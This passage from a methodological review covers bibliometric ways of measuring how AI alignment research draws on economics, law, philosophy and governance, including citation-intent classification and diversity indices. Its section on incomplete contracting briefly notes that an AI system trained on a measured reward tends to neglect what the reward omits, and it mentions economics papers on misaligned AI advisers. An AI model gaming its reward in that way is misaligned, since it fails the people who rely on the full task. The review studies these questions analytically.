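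The study shows the overlap between AI and governance as a band in a diagram. The width of each band depends partly on how many documents the clusters contain, so it does not measure the rate of contact between them. The governance cluster also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. The search would miss an alignment paper that never mentions existential or global catastrophic risk. Repeating the analysis with separate collections on alignment and AI governance, and adjusting for their sizes, would give a much better measure of contact between the two fields.

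### Economists who study misaligned AI

Individual papers show that economists have studied alignment problems. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several of these papers. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study how much information a designer should give an AI system that may be misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask when people can benefit from an AI adviser that may not share their goals. Ely and Szentes (2023) model an evolutionary process in which misaligned AI prevails.

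The guide is meant to recruit economists, so its list is not evidence of how common such papers are. A paper's subject also doesn't show whom it cites. Economists have long modeled conflicts between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. An economist could apply those models to AI and cite only other economists.

Publication data may also understate economists' interest. The guide suggests that microeconomic papers on outright catastrophe may be hard to publish, because economists like to study trade-offs and an existential catastrophe is an extreme case. Some of this work might therefore remain in working papers or on forums.

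Alignment researchers borrow from economics too, sometimes in documents that a citation index may not cover. The guide reproduces an open question from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. The question engages closely with economic theory, since it depends on one assumption in a proof by Carroll (2015). Carroll showed that a simple contract paying the agent a fixed share of the output is optimal when the principal does not know everything the agent could do. The proof assumes that no action can cause severe harm, which is unsafe to assume about AI. The institute therefore asks what arrangement would be best if the principal must balance usefulness against the risk of catastrophe.

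The economics database RePEc lists three citations to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a working paper which concludes that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on alignment research. Because RePEc mainly covers economics, its count probably misses most citations from alignment researchers. RePEc also lists other versions of the paper, which an analyst would have to merge.

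*Self-referentiality and asymmetric knowledge flows between journals. The case of economics* (2026) is a larger source. It covers the references in 34 clusters of journals, including one of 22 journals on innovation and technology and one of 16 on labour economics. The references include conference papers and repositories as well as journal articles. Matching them against a list of alignment papers would show how often economists cite alignment research and which kinds of economists do so.

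### Policy documents that cite research

Governments can use AI safety research that no social scientist has cited. Overton, which launched in 2019, indexes policy documents and records their references to research and to one another. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) examines how these references are distributed and how that may limit the data. Researchers have used Overton to measure how visible individual academics are in policy documents, and they could do the same for a list of alignment papers.

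A count of citations in policy documents could overstate the influence of AI safety research on government. A citation shows that the document's author noticed the research, but that author may not be a policymaker. If the index includes think-tank reports, for example, a safety researcher at a think tank could be citing a colleague. Separating government documents from the rest and checking whether the same people wrote both the policy document and the research would help.

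### What a direct count would require

Most of the data for a direct study exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their annotated set of safety papers, RePEc lists economics papers, and OpenAlex records citations between works in all these fields. Governance papers would be harder to find, because governance research has no central venue.

The analyst could compute the observed-to-expected ratio that Li and colleagues use, but with an expected number based on citation totals instead of numbers of papers:

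Rᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ / (Oᵢ Iⱼ / C)

Here Cᵢⱼ is the number of citations from field *i* to field *j*, Oᵢ is the number that field *i* makes, Iⱼ is the number that field *j* receives, and C is the total. Suppose alignment papers make 50,000 of a million citations and economics papers receive 100,000. We would then expect 5,000 citations from alignment to economics by chance. If there are actually 500, the ratio is 0.1.

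Almost any two disciplines would score below 1 because researchers mostly cite their own field, so the ratio needs to be compared with those for other pairs of fields. If computer vision papers cited economics at a ratio of 0.02, alignment's ratio, though low, would be five times as high. The ratio should also be calculated separately for each direction and year, because a field can cite only what others have already written.

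Gaps in the data would affect the result. Many law review articles and forum posts have no DOI, the identifier that Li and colleagues used to find papers. Databases also treat versions of a paper differently. Li and colleagues report that "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, had 206,819 citations in Google Scholar but only 6,466 in OpenAlex, although another part of their study gives 21,210. Economists often circulate a working paper for years before a journal publishes it, so an analyst who doesn't merge versions could miss many of the citations between economics and AI research.

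### An economic idea in alignment research

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" shows how much these measures can miss. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, wrote the paper and presented it at the AIES conference in 2019. They compare the goal a designer gives an AI system to a contract between an employer and a worker. Neither can specify what should happen in every situation, because people cannot foresee them all and spelling out more of them takes more work.

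One result they draw on comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Suppose a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, *e₁*, and one the employer cannot, *e₂*. The worker finds both equally tiring and receives

w = a + b e₁

Whenever *b* is positive, moving an hour from the second task to the first raises the worker's pay without adding work, so the worker neglects the second task completely. If the employer needs both tasks done, a flat wage (*b* = 0) may work better, since a worker who earns the same from either task may divide the time as asked. An AI system trained to maximise a measured reward has the same incentive to neglect whatever the reward leaves out. The flat wage is hard to apply to AI training, though, because a system can't learn from a constant reward.

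Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal draws more on law. A worker whose contract mentions only carrying boxes will still walk around a vase in the way, because the worker knows that law and custom supply the terms the contract leaves out. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no such background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building AI systems that can work out which unstated rules a community would apply.

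McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) cite the paper in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 publications. They reject its claim that the difficulty of stating goals accounts for the whole alignment problem, calling it too reductionist. They also cite the paper as an example of what philosophy and legal studies contribute, although much of its theory comes from economics. Their database search covered only papers tagged as computer science, and they later excluded those that focused on governance, so the review cannot show whether economists or lawyers also use the idea. Sorting all the publications that cite the paper by field would show whether they do.

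Each bibliometric measure would record something different about this paper:

- **Shared authors:** A network with disciplinary labels would gain one link between a computer scientist and a legal scholar. Roytburg and Miller's network has no such labels, and it leaves the paper out anyway because it starts in 2020.
- **Team type:** Markus and colleagues would probably class the authors as a social science team, without distinguishing law from economics.
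- **Subject:** Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count all AIES papers as ethics, so they would treat this one as an ethics paper on a safety problem.
- **Vocabulary:** A simple word count could exaggerate its closeness to both fields, because "agent" means someone acting for a principal in economics but a system that takes actions in AI.

Citations would show the paper's original borrowing from other fields but probably not how it spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the paper has 60 references: 30 to economics, 15 to law and 15 to computer science. Its diversity index is 0.625. A hundred later alignment papers then use its argument. Each cites it along with 39 other works, and the database classes all 40 as computer science. Each later paper therefore has an index of zero, and economics receives only 30 of the 4,060 references in total, or 0.7%. To find the economics in those hundred papers,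 an analyst would have to follow the citations back two steps, from each paper to its sources and then to the works those sources cite. Something similar happens in explainable AI, where computer scientists cite Miller's survey instead of the social science it summarises.

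## What papers do with the work they cite

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" cites economists and bases its argument on their results. Another paper could cite the same economists in its first paragraph and never use their work again, and a count of references would not distinguish the two. Researchers therefore look at citation intent, which is whether a reference supplies background, a method or a result. Some judge intent by reading the papers, and others use software.

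### Why authors cite

In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) describe two traditional theories of why authors cite. According to Robert Merton's normative theory, authors cite mainly to give their colleagues credit. Social constructivists reply that authors also cite to persuade readers and to protect their claims from attack. A reference to a political philosopher in an alignment paper could therefore acknowledge a debt, or it may only make the paper look better grounded. Nicolaisen later proposed that authors avoid careless references because they fear criticism from their peers. That fear is probably weaker when authors cite other disciplines, since few reviewers at a machine learning conference would notice that a paper had misread a philosopher.

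In a survey reported in *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), 9,380 researchers rated how much 17,154 of their own references had influenced their choices in a paper. They rated the influence of 54% of the references as "minor" or "very minor", which meant at most an effect on a small part of the paper, such as an added sentence. References they found before a project began influenced them most. Those they found while drafting the manuscript scored about a point lower on a five-point scale, and the researchers knew their contents less well.

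Highly cited works were more likely to be major influences. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared references made by the same author and estimated that a work with one citation had a 6.2% chance of being a major influence, while a work with 10,000 had a 20.6% chance. So when computer scientists keep citing the same few works from another discipline, as they do in explainable AI, those works may have influenced their research. However, the survey does not separate references within a discipline from those outside it. Asking alignment researchers how much the economists and philosophers they cite influenced them would measure influence more directly than any database, although people forget influences and may not admit how little of a work they read.

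### "Democratization" in machine learning papers

Machine learning researchers often write that a cheaper or simpler tool will "democratize" AI. In *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024) checked whether papers that use such words draw on scholarship about democracy. They searched the ACL Anthology and papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS for words containing "democra", removed party names and other irrelevant uses, and kept 916 excerpts from 506 papers. The largest group, 213 papers, discussed "democratization", mostly meaning easier access to a technology. Three-quarters of these papers gave no goal for it.

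Under 29% of the references in the 506 papers on democracy went to disciplines other than computer science, mathematics and linguistics. Subramonian and colleagues note that this pooled figure need not mean low engagement, and it is high for the field. In Wahle and colleagues' larger collection of natural language processing papers, only 7.8% of citations went outside the same three subjects, so the share in the democracy papers is almost four times as large. Political science received 5.8% of the democracy papers' references, compared with at most 1% in the larger collection. The ratio is only approximate because the two collections cover different conferences and years.

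Individual papers varied widely around the average. Of the 506 papers, 181 cited no outside work, 88 cited exactly one and 220 cited more. (The study does not account for the other 17.) Subramonian and colleagues call the engagement poor because most papers cited one outside work or none. Semantic Scholar's software classed 82.3% of the outside references as background, 15.5% as methods and 2.14% as results. Subramonian and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers use other disciplines mainly to frame their work. That may be right, but they report no such breakdown for references within computing, and most of those could be background too.

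### Does intent predict engagement?

To check whether these labels are meaningful, Subramonian and colleagues closely read the 15 papers that cited outside work for background, for methods and for results. The nine that cited political science or economics in all three ways engaged seriously with ideas about democracy, and the other six did not. The researchers praise a paper on tolerance in online discussions, which based its method on theories of deliberation and used the same theories to interpret its results.

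A paper may cite work from outside computing for a method that has nothing to do with the paper's subject. The second most-cited outside reference in the collection is the article that introduced Cohen's kappa, a statistic that measures agreement between annotators. A computer scientist who cites it in a paper on democracy has borrowed a method from another discipline but has not learned anything about democracy from it.

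Word counts were a worse measure of engagement. The researchers also read the nine papers that mentioned democracy seven times or more, and found that frequent mentions did not necessarily mean deeper engagement. Some were mathematical papers about "democratic" objects that have no connection to politics.

All nine papers engaged with democratic theory, but with so few papers the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 100%. The readers also knew why they had chosen each paper, which could have biased their judgment. More importantly, the test shows that papers with this pattern of citations tend to engage with democratic theory, but not how many papers without the pattern also do. The nine make up 1.8% of the collection, and if 50 papers engaged, the test would have missed at least 41 of them. Reading a random sample of the remaining papers would give an estimate of how many it missed.

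Papers with many references are also more likely to pass the test. If each outside reference has a 2.14% chance of the "result" label, a paper with two such references has about a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a paper with fifty has a 66% chance. The test may therefore only detect long lists of political science references, in which case a simple count would work as well. Labeling errors could also make the test less reliable. If the software mistook 2% of background references for results, those mistakes would account for about three-quarters of the "result" labels.

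Citation intent is therefore a promising way to find papers worth reading, but this study does not show that it measures how much papers engage with the work they cite. In another part of the study, the researchers read 30 papers on democratization and found none that considered what was being democratized. Publishing the intent labels for those 30 papers would be an easy additional check.

### A larger test in computational social science

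No one appears to have repeated this validation on other papers. Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026) come closest in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, a study of 2,031 natural language processing papers on social science subjects. They argue that the usual categories are too coarse, because "background" covers both the theory behind a paper and a passing mention. They instead classify citations by seven purposes, one of which covers references that both support a claim and shape the method. In their example, a paper cites evidence that people with depression use pronouns differently, and its authors therefore change how their software filters pronouns.

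Five annotators labelled about 1,000 citations, and at least two of them agreed on 950. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Purpose of the citation | Other disciplines (413) | Computer science and linguistics (537) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions related work | 39% | 38% |
| Supports a claim | 24% | 16% |
| Uses a method or tool directly | 13% | 21% |
| Compares or criticises | 8% | 14% |
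| Supplies the basis for an idea or method | 4% | 5% |
| Supports a claim and supplies a basis | 6% | 3% |
| Defines a term | 6% | 3% |

AI safety researchers tend to take claims and definitions from other disciplines and tools from their own. They base an idea or method on works from other disciplines at least as often as on works from their own (11% of the time versus 8%), though the difference could be due to chance.

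Sudharsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that papers engage more deeply with their own discipline. They base this on a second measure, a score from 1 to 5 for how deeply a paper engages with each work it cites. They scored 100 works by hand, fitted a regression to predict the score from the purposes and locations of the citations, and applied it to 34,956 pairs of citing paper and cited work. Of these pairs, 64.1% received the lowest score and only 2.3% received a 4 or 5.

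The predicted score rises with the number of times a paper mentions a work. A software tool that comes up in every experiment can therefore score well, while a theory that shaped the whole design may score poorly if the paper cites it only once. The software that assigned the purposes was also weak, scoring 0.56 where 1 is perfect. Some of the published totals also look wrong, because they imply that papers mention each work from computer science or linguistics 28 times on average, but each outside work only 1.1 times. The hand-labelled citations are safer evidence, and they show that papers use outside work differently, but not clearly more shallowly.

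*The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the 2,544 psychology publications cited in 1,006 papers on language models. Like the two studies above, it does not single out alignment.

### The theory of value in alignment papers

Alignment researchers often write about human values, a subject with a long literature in philosophy and anthropology. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what these researchers mean by "values". The team read 94 influential papers and answered 13 questions about the philosophical position of each, rather than classifying their references.

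The researchers began with four papers, each with over 1,000 citations. Three describe how to train AI systems from human preferences or feedback, and the fourth proposes that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They collected 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, ranked them by citations, and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two people annotated each remaining paper by answering a set of questions. The table gives seven of these questions, with the annotators' raw agreement and Cohen's kappa.

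| Question | Main answers | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define or describe value? | No: 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Are values measurable? | Yes: 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Are values preferences or principles? | Preferences: 82%; principles: 9% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | Yes: 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Does it say whose values? | No: 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Is its account of values thin or thick? | Thin: 66%; thick: 3% | 53% | 0.24 |
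| Do values change? | No: 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Utility maximisation means choosing whatever scores highest on a single scale. A thick account describes values within the life of a society, while a thin one treats them only as a means of evaluating or calculating. The other questions include whether there is one fundamental value or several, whether values belong to individuals or groups, and whether an AI system could develop values of its own.

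Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70%. Even high agreement can be weak evidence of reliability when nearly all the answers are the same. Two annotators who each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would agree 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²), not far below the 75% agreement that the study's annotators reached on whether a paper defines value. The broad finding that most papers treat values as measurable preferences is fairly secure, but the results on thick accounts and on change are not.

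The researchers write that 29 papers reported how many people rated a model's answers, and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. These figures can't both be right, because if 29 papers were the other 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, and the sample contained only 94.

### How the seeds and the annotators' views shape the result

The choice of seed papers largely determined the main result. Papers that cite the founding work on learning from human preferences will mostly treat values as preferences. Smart and colleagues concede that the 87% for utility maximisation is "not surprising", because it is built into this way of training. Had they started from Iason Gabriel's "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment", a philosophical article they also cite, they would probably have found more definitions and more principles. Their percentages describe one influential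 technical tradition and should not be generalised to all alignment research.

The researchers are also open critics of that tradition. They call their paper a "critical intervention", consider economic theory a poor account of what people value, and recommend anthropology as an alternative. Their views could easily affect a judgement that an account of values is thin, though they hardly affect a question such as whether a paper reports its number of raters. Having an alignment researcher annotate the same papers independently would show how large the effect is.

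Reviews also differ in what they count as a definition. McKinlay and colleagues checked whether each paper in their review of value alignment defined the term, and they accepted a proposed method as an indirect definition. By a similar standard, many of the 79% of papers that Smart and colleagues fault would count as defining value through the way they measure it.

Some alignment researchers deliberately leave values undefined. In one paper in the sample, Leike and colleagues claim that their approach works with any ethical paradigm, given enough feedback. In another, Burns and colleagues argue that an AI researcher can be made safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the philosophy of human values. On this view, a method for learning preferences doesn't need a theory of value, just as a voting system doesn't need a theory of good policy.

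Smart and colleagues answer that the method is not neutral. Training a system to maximise a score derived from people's choices assumes that values are individual, stable and comparable on one scale. They fear that these assumptions will become standard practice before anyone examines them. The disagreement is about whether later work can still correct the assumptions. A survey of papers cannot settle that, because it records what researchers assume, not how the resulting systems behave.

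The study suggests that philosophy has had little effect on how these papers treat values, while economics has had a large one. Treating choices as evidence of preferences, and preferences as a quantity to maximise, is an economist's approach. Smart and colleagues do not trace how it reached alignment researchers. Many may have learned it from AI textbooks, in which case their papers could draw heavily on economics while citing almost no economists.

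### What software can classify

Reading 94 papers twice takes about 94 hours at half an hour each. At the same pace, reading Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 3,550 papers twice would take 3,550 hours, or about two working years. Researchers have therefore tried for decades to automate the work. They usually score the results with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the software's labels that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the relevant citations that it finds:

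F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Models score much lower at classifying citations when there are more categories. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, tested twelve open language models on two standard datasets. SciCite, from Cohan et al. (2019), *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, has three categories: background, method and comparison of results. The best model scored 80 out of 100 on SciCite after seeing a few examples and 87 after further training. On the other dataset, which has six categories, it scored 62 and 68. The best specialised systems listed in the study scored 89 on SciCite and 77 on the other dataset. The language models were small and are now old, so stronger ones may do better.

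A more recent classifier still makes many errors. *MUSES*, a 2026 study of how to find the literature that will shape a researcher's next paper, separates "generative" citations from the rest. Two people labelled the same 300 passages by six roles and agreed with a kappa of 0.72. The classifier, trained on labels from GPT-5.4-mini, found 93% of the generative citations, but 37% of the citations it labelled generative were not. The test set contained extra generative citations, so this error rate would probably be higher in ordinary papers.

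*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of half a million papers, used GPT-4.1-mini to sort citations into background, use and extension. Three sentences of context gave better results than the full paper.

### One footnote, 450 readings

In 1977, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert objected that competent readers may disagree about a citation's purpose, a problem that better software would not remove. His example was a footnote by Chubin and Moitra, who wrote that Derek de Solla Price had introduced the distinction between "references" and "citations" and that Gilbert and Woolgar had then "reiterated" it. The footnote looks like routine credit, but Gilbert thought it could be a veiled reprimand because he and Woolgar had not cited Price when they defined the terms.

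Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, gave the same footnote to GPT-5. Given only the wording, the model classed the citation as supplementary in all 30 runs. Simons then supplied the full texts and asked for alternative interpretations, collecting 450 over 90 runs. The model picked out the same clues as Gilbert, but more often interpreted them as placing the paper in a tradition than as a reprimand. The prompt also affected the answers. The idea that the footnote was there to teach newcomers appeared only when the prompt had mentioned such citations as an example. A model can therefore label a citation consistently even when the citation's meaning is open to dispute.

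Criticism matters in the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, where researchers may cite the other side to reject it. It may also become harder to find. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares citations written by people with citations that language models wrote for the same passages, and reports that the models' citations are less critical. If researchers increasingly let models draft their related-work sections, a friendlier tone between the two fields might reflect the use of models more than the researchers' own views.

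In the most relevant test for AI safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna score how papers treat the other field, and its scores initially agreed only modestly with theirs. Language models can now sort citations into broad categories well enough to reveal large differences between groups of papers, but the evidence does not yet support relying on them to assess a single paper or count a rare kind of citation.

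Software and reading work better together. An analyst could let a model label every reference from alignment papers to economics, then read a random sample from each category and correct the total. If *qₖ* is the share of references that the model puts in category *k*, and *cₖ* is the share of the hand-read sample from that category that really supplies a method, the corrected share of method references is

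s = Σ qₖ cₖ

If the model labels 10% of the references as methods, and readers confirm 70% of those but find that 5% of the remaining references also supply methods, the corrected share is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 11.5%. Checking a few hundred citations would be enough for a rough estimate, if at least one reader knows the economics.

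## Whether the indicators agree and what they leave out

Entropy and the diversity index *D* ignore how far apart fields are. With narrow categories like OpenAlex's, a paper that cites ten works on artificial intelligence, five on computer vision and five on information systems gets the same scores as one that cites ten on artificial intelligence, five on economics and five on law.

### Adding the distance between fields

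Rao-Stirling diversity corrects this. Rafols and Meyer (2009), in *Diversity and network coherence as indicators of interdisciplinarity*, divide diversity into variety (the number of fields), balance (how evenly the references spread over them) and distance (how much the fields differ). The index combines all three:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of references to field *i*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between fields *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1. The sum covers every pair of different fields, counted in both orders. If all distances are 1, Δ equals *D*.

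With invented distances of 0.1 between the computing fields and 0.8 between artificial intelligence, economics and law, the two papers look very different:

| References | Distance | *D* | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AI, 5 computer vision, 5 information systems | 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.06 |
| 10 AI, 5 economics, 5 law | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 18 AI, 1 economics, 1 law | 0.8 | 0.185 | 0.15 |
| 10 AI, 10 economics | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.40 |

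The last two rows are variations on the second paper. Less balance lowers its score to 0.15, and dropping law, which reduces variety, lowers it to 0.40.

The index is also less sensitive to a database splitting a field. A paper whose 20 references are all categorized as artificial intelligence has a *D* of zero. If the database moves half of them to a new category called machine learning, *D* jumps to 0.5. If the distance between the two categories is 0.04, Δ rises only to 0.02. Applying the index to Li and colleagues' AI papers would show whether they shifted from distant disciplines to nearby branches of computing while their entropy stayed stable.

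A high score still does not show that a paper combines the fields it cites. Rafols and Meyer therefore also measure coherence, which is how much a paper's references cite the same works. If an alignment paper cites economics and machine learning papers that share no sources, it may be connecting them for the first time or only mentioning them side by side. If the references share many sources, the paper probably belongs to an established specialty that spans both disciplines.

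### Measures that should agree

Wang and Schneider (2018), in *Consistency and validity of interdisciplinarity measures*, calculated 23 versions of 16 measures for 224 subject categories in the Web of Science. They used the references of articles from 2010. Some of the correlations were high, but others were close to zero:

| Measures compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entropy and *D* | 0.86 |
| *D* and betweenness | 0.07 |
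| *D* and Rao-Stirling, similarity from shared sources | 0.01 |
| *D* and Rao-Stirling, similarity from mutual citation | 0.60 |
| Rao-Stirling with one kind of similarity and with the other | 0.18 |

The first three Rao-Stirling figures in such a comparison depend on how an analyst defines the distance between fields. Two fields may count as close because they cite the same fields in similar proportions, or because they often cite each other. Both definitions are reasonable, but the last row shows that they produce almost unrelated rankings. (That row averages the index over individual papers, while the two above it pool each category's references.)

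Betweenness describes a category's position in a network and *D* describes the spread of its references, so a low correlation between them is not a fault. The correlation of 0.18 is more troubling because both versions have the same name. Two versions of Rao-Stirling diversity also disagree about mathematics, which ranks 221st of the 224 categories if the analyst averages diversity over papers and 79th if the analyst pools all the references. These two versions have a correlation of 0.91 across all categories, so strong overall agreement is compatible with a large disagreement about one field.

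Wang and Schneider recommend that policy studies stop using the current measures. That advice makes sense for ranking fields or awarding money, but not for every use. A comparison over time can keep the formula and categories fixed, and some findings need no index. For example, Wahle and colleagues found a rising share of citations going to computer science, which is easier to interpret than a change in *D*.

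New indices can introduce new problems. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, objects that Rao-Stirling diversity merges variety and balance into one term, and proposes multiplying three separate measures instead. In a test on the patents of 20 cities, the new index had a correlation of 0.42 with Rao-Stirling diversity, which was not statistically significant. However, Leydesdorff measures balance with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when the categories have equal shares, so a city with its patents spread evenly over all categories would have a diversity of zero. Using one minus the Gini coefficient would avoid this.

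### Mixed teams and mixed references

Markus and colleagues measured the disciplines of authors, while Wahle and colleagues measured those of references. Two studies outside AI show how far one measure can substitute for the other. Both studies use integrated diversity, which is 1/(1 − Δ) and can be read as an effective number of completely distinct fields. The two example papers score 1.07 and 2 on this measure.

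Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interdisciplinarity and collaboration*, compared authors' departments with reference lists in 157,710 articles from the journal *PLoS ONE*. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.087 for integrated diversity, 0.129 for the number of fields, 0.165 for the distance between fields and −0.022 for balance. One article on science and policy had 52 authors, whose departments covered 12 of the study's 13 disciplines. It ranked in the top 0.02% for the diversity of its departments but about three-quarters of the way down for the diversity of its references.

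Noisy labels explain part of the weak correlation. The researchers inferred disciplines from words in department names, so a single biochemistry department counted as both biology and chemistry. Random errors weaken a correlation, but even if half the variation in each measure were noise, the usual correction would only raise the correlation from 0.087 to about 0.17.

Better labels give a clearer relationship. Every Italian professor belongs officially to one of 370 fields, and Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, used these fields to study 43,667 publications. The table shows the average integrated diversity of the references:

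| Number of authors | All from one field | Two fields | Three fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.27 | 3.58 | – |
| 3 | 3.36 | 3.76 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 3.52 | 3.97 | 4.41 |

Teams from more fields cite more widely than teams of the same size from fewer fields. Some of the difference may come from the subjects, since mathematicians and computer scientists, whose reference lists are narrow, wrote almost a quarter of the papers by one-field teams. The scores of mixed and one-field teams also overlap heavily. If the scores followed bell curves, the published means and standard deviations would imply that a paper by a mixed team has more diverse references than a paper by a one-field team only about 58% of the time.

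The three papers with the most diverse references in the collection each had a single author. Someone who has learned several fields can combine them alone, and Barthel and Seidl (2017) found that such individuals played a major role in groundwater research compared with mixed teams. A fall in mixed teams therefore does not show that AI papers draw on fewer disciplines. Markus and colleagues could check by measuring how diverse the references in the same papers are.

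### Errors in the field labels

All these measures depend on a database assigning works to the right fields. The Web of Science classifies journals, so each article takes its journal's categories. Wang and Schneider call the details of this scheme arbitrary. Semantic Scholar labels individual publications, which better suits venues that publish work from several fields but depends on the accuracy of its software. Classification can go wrong, as shown by the misfiled law and psychology papers in Jacovi's data and the prominence of computational mechanics in Li and colleagues' OpenAlex data.

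Semantic Scholar's classifier is right about 86% of the time. Suppose a literature cites only computer science, and the 14% of wrong labels fall evenly on the other 22 fields. Its index would be

*D* = 1 − 0.86² − 22 × (0.14/22)² = 0.26

The correct value is zero. The index for natural language processing is at most 0.33, so wrong labels could account for much of that field's apparent diversity. The classifier may be more accurate for computer science than for other fields, which would make the problem smaller.

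Constant error rates distort trends less. If the software labels 86% of computer science works and 2% of other works as computer science, a real change of 10 percentage points appears as 8.4. The rise that Wahle and colleagues report would then be an underestimate. But the software may have less text to use for older works, so its accuracy needs checking decade by decade.

Misclassification distorts the counts for rare fields most, which matters for any count of citations from alignment to economics. Suppose 0.5% of alignment papers' references are to economics, and the software correctly labels 86% of these but also labels 0.2% of all other references as economics. The measured share would be 0.63%, and about a third of the references counted would be mislabelled. Reading all the references labelled as economics would remove the false ones, but finding the missed ones would require reading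 a sample of the rest.

Classifying researchers by their earlier papers can magnify errors in how those papers are labelled. If the database puts 5% of computer scientists' papers in the wrong group, 23% of computer scientists with five earlier papers would have at least one mislabelled paper, which is enough for Markus and colleagues to give them a second discipline. This problem is separate from the circularity of Roytburg and Miller's author labels.

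### Exchange that leaves no trace

Even perfect labels would describe only what authors put in their papers, so they would miss some contributions from other disciplines. A lawyer who referees an alignment paper usually remains anonymous, and an economist who explains incentive contracts in conversation may be thanked in the acknowledgements or not mentioned at all. An engineer with interactional expertise in economics can learn from economists which results matter, then use one without a co-author from that field.

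Forum discussions are easier to find, but bibliometric datasets rarely include them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts because the posts usually lack useful metadata, although AI safety researchers often discuss their latest work there. The LessWrong readers who advised the Columbia students about their map of AI safety would not necessarily appear as authors or references in the finished study.

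Exchange between disciplines that the data miss would matter less for comparing fields if the missing share were similar in each. That share may be different in AI safety, where researchers rely heavily on forums and career programmes. If conversation often replaces formal collaboration there, author lists will make AI safety look more isolated than a field whose members meet mainly through joint projects.

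Acknowledgements could reveal some of this exchange. Gnewuch and colleagues used them to identify funders, but many also name people who gave comments. An analyst could look up the publications of everyone thanked in a set of alignment papers and compare their disciplines with those of the co-authors. If economists and lawyers made up 3% of the co-authors but 12% of the people thanked, author lists would be missing a good deal of contact with those disciplines. Some authors may thank a prominent person who gave little help, so the analyst would need to ask a sample of authors what each person they thanked contributed.

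Specialist vocabulary can also indicate borrowing between disciplines. A term such as "incomplete contract" in alignment papers that cite no economics would show that the idea had spread from economics, though perhaps only through a textbook. Interviews could establish how it spread. Researchers would probably give better answers if asked to name someone from another discipline who changed a decision in a particular paper than if asked whether they value interdisciplinary work.

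Fieldwork can also distinguish kinds of collaboration that look alike in an author list. *From indicators to indicating interdisciplinarity* (Marres and de Rijcke, 2020) describes ethnographic research by Barry, Born and Weszkalnys in interdisciplinary laboratories. In some collaborations, one discipline leads and another fills a gap in its work, while in others the participants rethink what they are studying. For example, an ethicist who checks the consent forms for an alignment experiment and one who changes what the experiment measures might both be listed as co-authors.

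### What counting does well

Interviews and fieldwork have gaps too. An ethnographer may know one laboratory in detail but cannot easily tell whether the other 34 organisations in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety corpus work the same way. People forget where an idea came from, and those who enjoy working across disciplines may be more willing to talk about it. A bibliometric count can cover thousands of papers, including papers by people who would never answer a questionnaire.

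Counts can also refute a widespread impression. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified fewer than 1% of papers as radical confrontation, although someone who followed only the fiercest arguments between AI safety and AI ethics might expect hostility throughout the research literature. Their classifier would have to have missed hundreds of such papers for them to be common. Similarly, most of the authors Acuna and Liang counted at AI ethics conferences came from computing, though someone might assume that most were philosophers and lawyers.

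Other researchers can repeat a count, change a disputed choice and see whether the result still holds. Roytburg and Miller published enough figures for readers to work out that their homophily calculation must have counted mixed authors as belonging to one side or the other. It would be much harder to find a comparable mistake in someone's general impression of a field. Such checks depend on researchers publishing their data, code and the exact rules they used.

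### Building indicators with the people measured

Marres and de Rijcke argue that indicators organise research as well as describe it, because a published map gives people categories to accept or reject and helps determine who takes part in the discussion. They regard interdisciplinarity as contested, since researchers disagree about which discipline should define the problem and whose methods should count. A measure that equates interdisciplinarity with the merging of knowledge can hide these disagreements.

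They therefore propose developing indicators with the research communities concerned, by combining citation analysis with interpretive methods and interactive maps. They tried this in a pilot study of AI. Rafols (2021) similarly argues for asking scientists and the users of research which combinations of knowledge are valuable, while accepting that they may disagree. He describes this as a move from indicators as finished products to "indicating" as an open process.

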